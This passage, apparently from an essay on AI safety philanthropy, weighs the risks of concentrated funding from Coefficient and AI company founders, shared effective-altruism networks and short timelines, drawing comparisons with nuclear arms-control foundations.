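There is a case for taking the money. Berger argues that government moves too slowly to build this expertise and that companies should not regulate themselves. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a critic of the movement behind much of this giving, would welcome Anthropic employees using their wealth to improve an industry they understand. He also thinks companies will find it hard to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide accountability. These views are compatible, because people from AI companies may be good judges of which research is useful even though they are poor judges of how strictly the state should regulate their employers.

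### One large donor and one outlook

Coefficient admits that it and Moskovitz's foundation provide a "concentrated share" of the funding for AI safety, and asks other donors to correct its blind spots. It also wants other donors because a conservative group has more influence with conservatives if conservatives fund it, and a European group benefits from European donors. Many leading grantees want less than half their money to come from one source, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept one more from Coefficient.

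MacArthur's departure hurt many nuclear groups at once. Losing Coefficient's support could hurt its grantees more, because many have expanded quickly on its money. Redwood is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with $68 million over three years. Toma found that large commitments over several years let nuclear groups try new approaches, which small restricted grants did not. Large grants are therefore worth making, but the recipients need other donors or reserves before the grants end.

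Money from the AI companies' founders would give grantees more sources of funding but wouldn't make their funding much more secure, because the sources would rise and fall together. The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The Nuclear Threat Initiative had the same problem with Ted Turner's AOL shares. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in 2022, its founder's charity had promised grants to AI groups, and some recipients had to return money. Anthropic has real customers and revenue, so its employees' gifts carry less of this risk. But a slump in AI would cut those gifts and the companies' safety budgets at the same time.

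Donors could also end up funding only people who share the same beliefs. Many people at the evaluators, the grantmakers and Anthropic belong to or came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and they tend to agree on which risks matter most. MATS alumni work both in AI companies and in the government institutes that test the companies' models. These ties help people share information, as they did for Soviet and American scientists, but they also make people less likely to question assumptions they all share.

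The arms controllers Emanuel Adler described at least argued among themselves, even though they had common rivals. Humanity AI may bring some of that disagreement to AI policy, since its members care more about jobs, education and democracy. But each year it spends about a tenth of what Coefficient plans to spend in 2026, and its first grants were small.

### Whether there is time to train people

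Ford began paying for university centres in 1973, and Ashton Carter's study reached the Senate 18 years later. If governments have to make the main decisions about AI within a few years, a student who starts a doctorate today may finish too late to help. Berger concedes a similar point in a footnote to his letter, where he quotes the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider's remark that people underestimate what they can do in five or ten years, and wonders how true that will remain as AI speeds up.

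Coefficient made its first grants in the AI field in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. By 2026 the field had already had more time to prepare than Carnegie's Soviet programme had between 1983 and the Nunn–Lugar Act. That early money helped produce the evaluators who entered Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn. William Perry's career shows that some of the useful nuclear experts were older.

A donor who expects to have little time should therefore pay experienced people to work out specific proposals, and support fellowships that put them into government within months. Doctoral scholarships make more sense for a donor who thinks the decisions will take decades. Coefficient is doing some of both. It has set up a team to plan for advanced AI arriving within the next few years, and it approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

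Carnegie, MacArthur and others moved quickly to fund the NRDC in 1986, when the offer from Moscow would not have stayed open for long. Coefficient now makes grants quickly as a matter of routine. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the one who investigated it, so colleagues have fewer chances to notice a conflict of interest or a weak plan.

Donors also have to compete with AI companies for staff. Coefficient says some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at those companies, and it expects to help its grantees pay more. An AI researcher who chooses a think tank over a company may give up a fortune, whereas a physicist who turned down Star Wars money in 1985 gave up a research grant. The think tank may also be asking that company's founders to help pay the researcher's salary.
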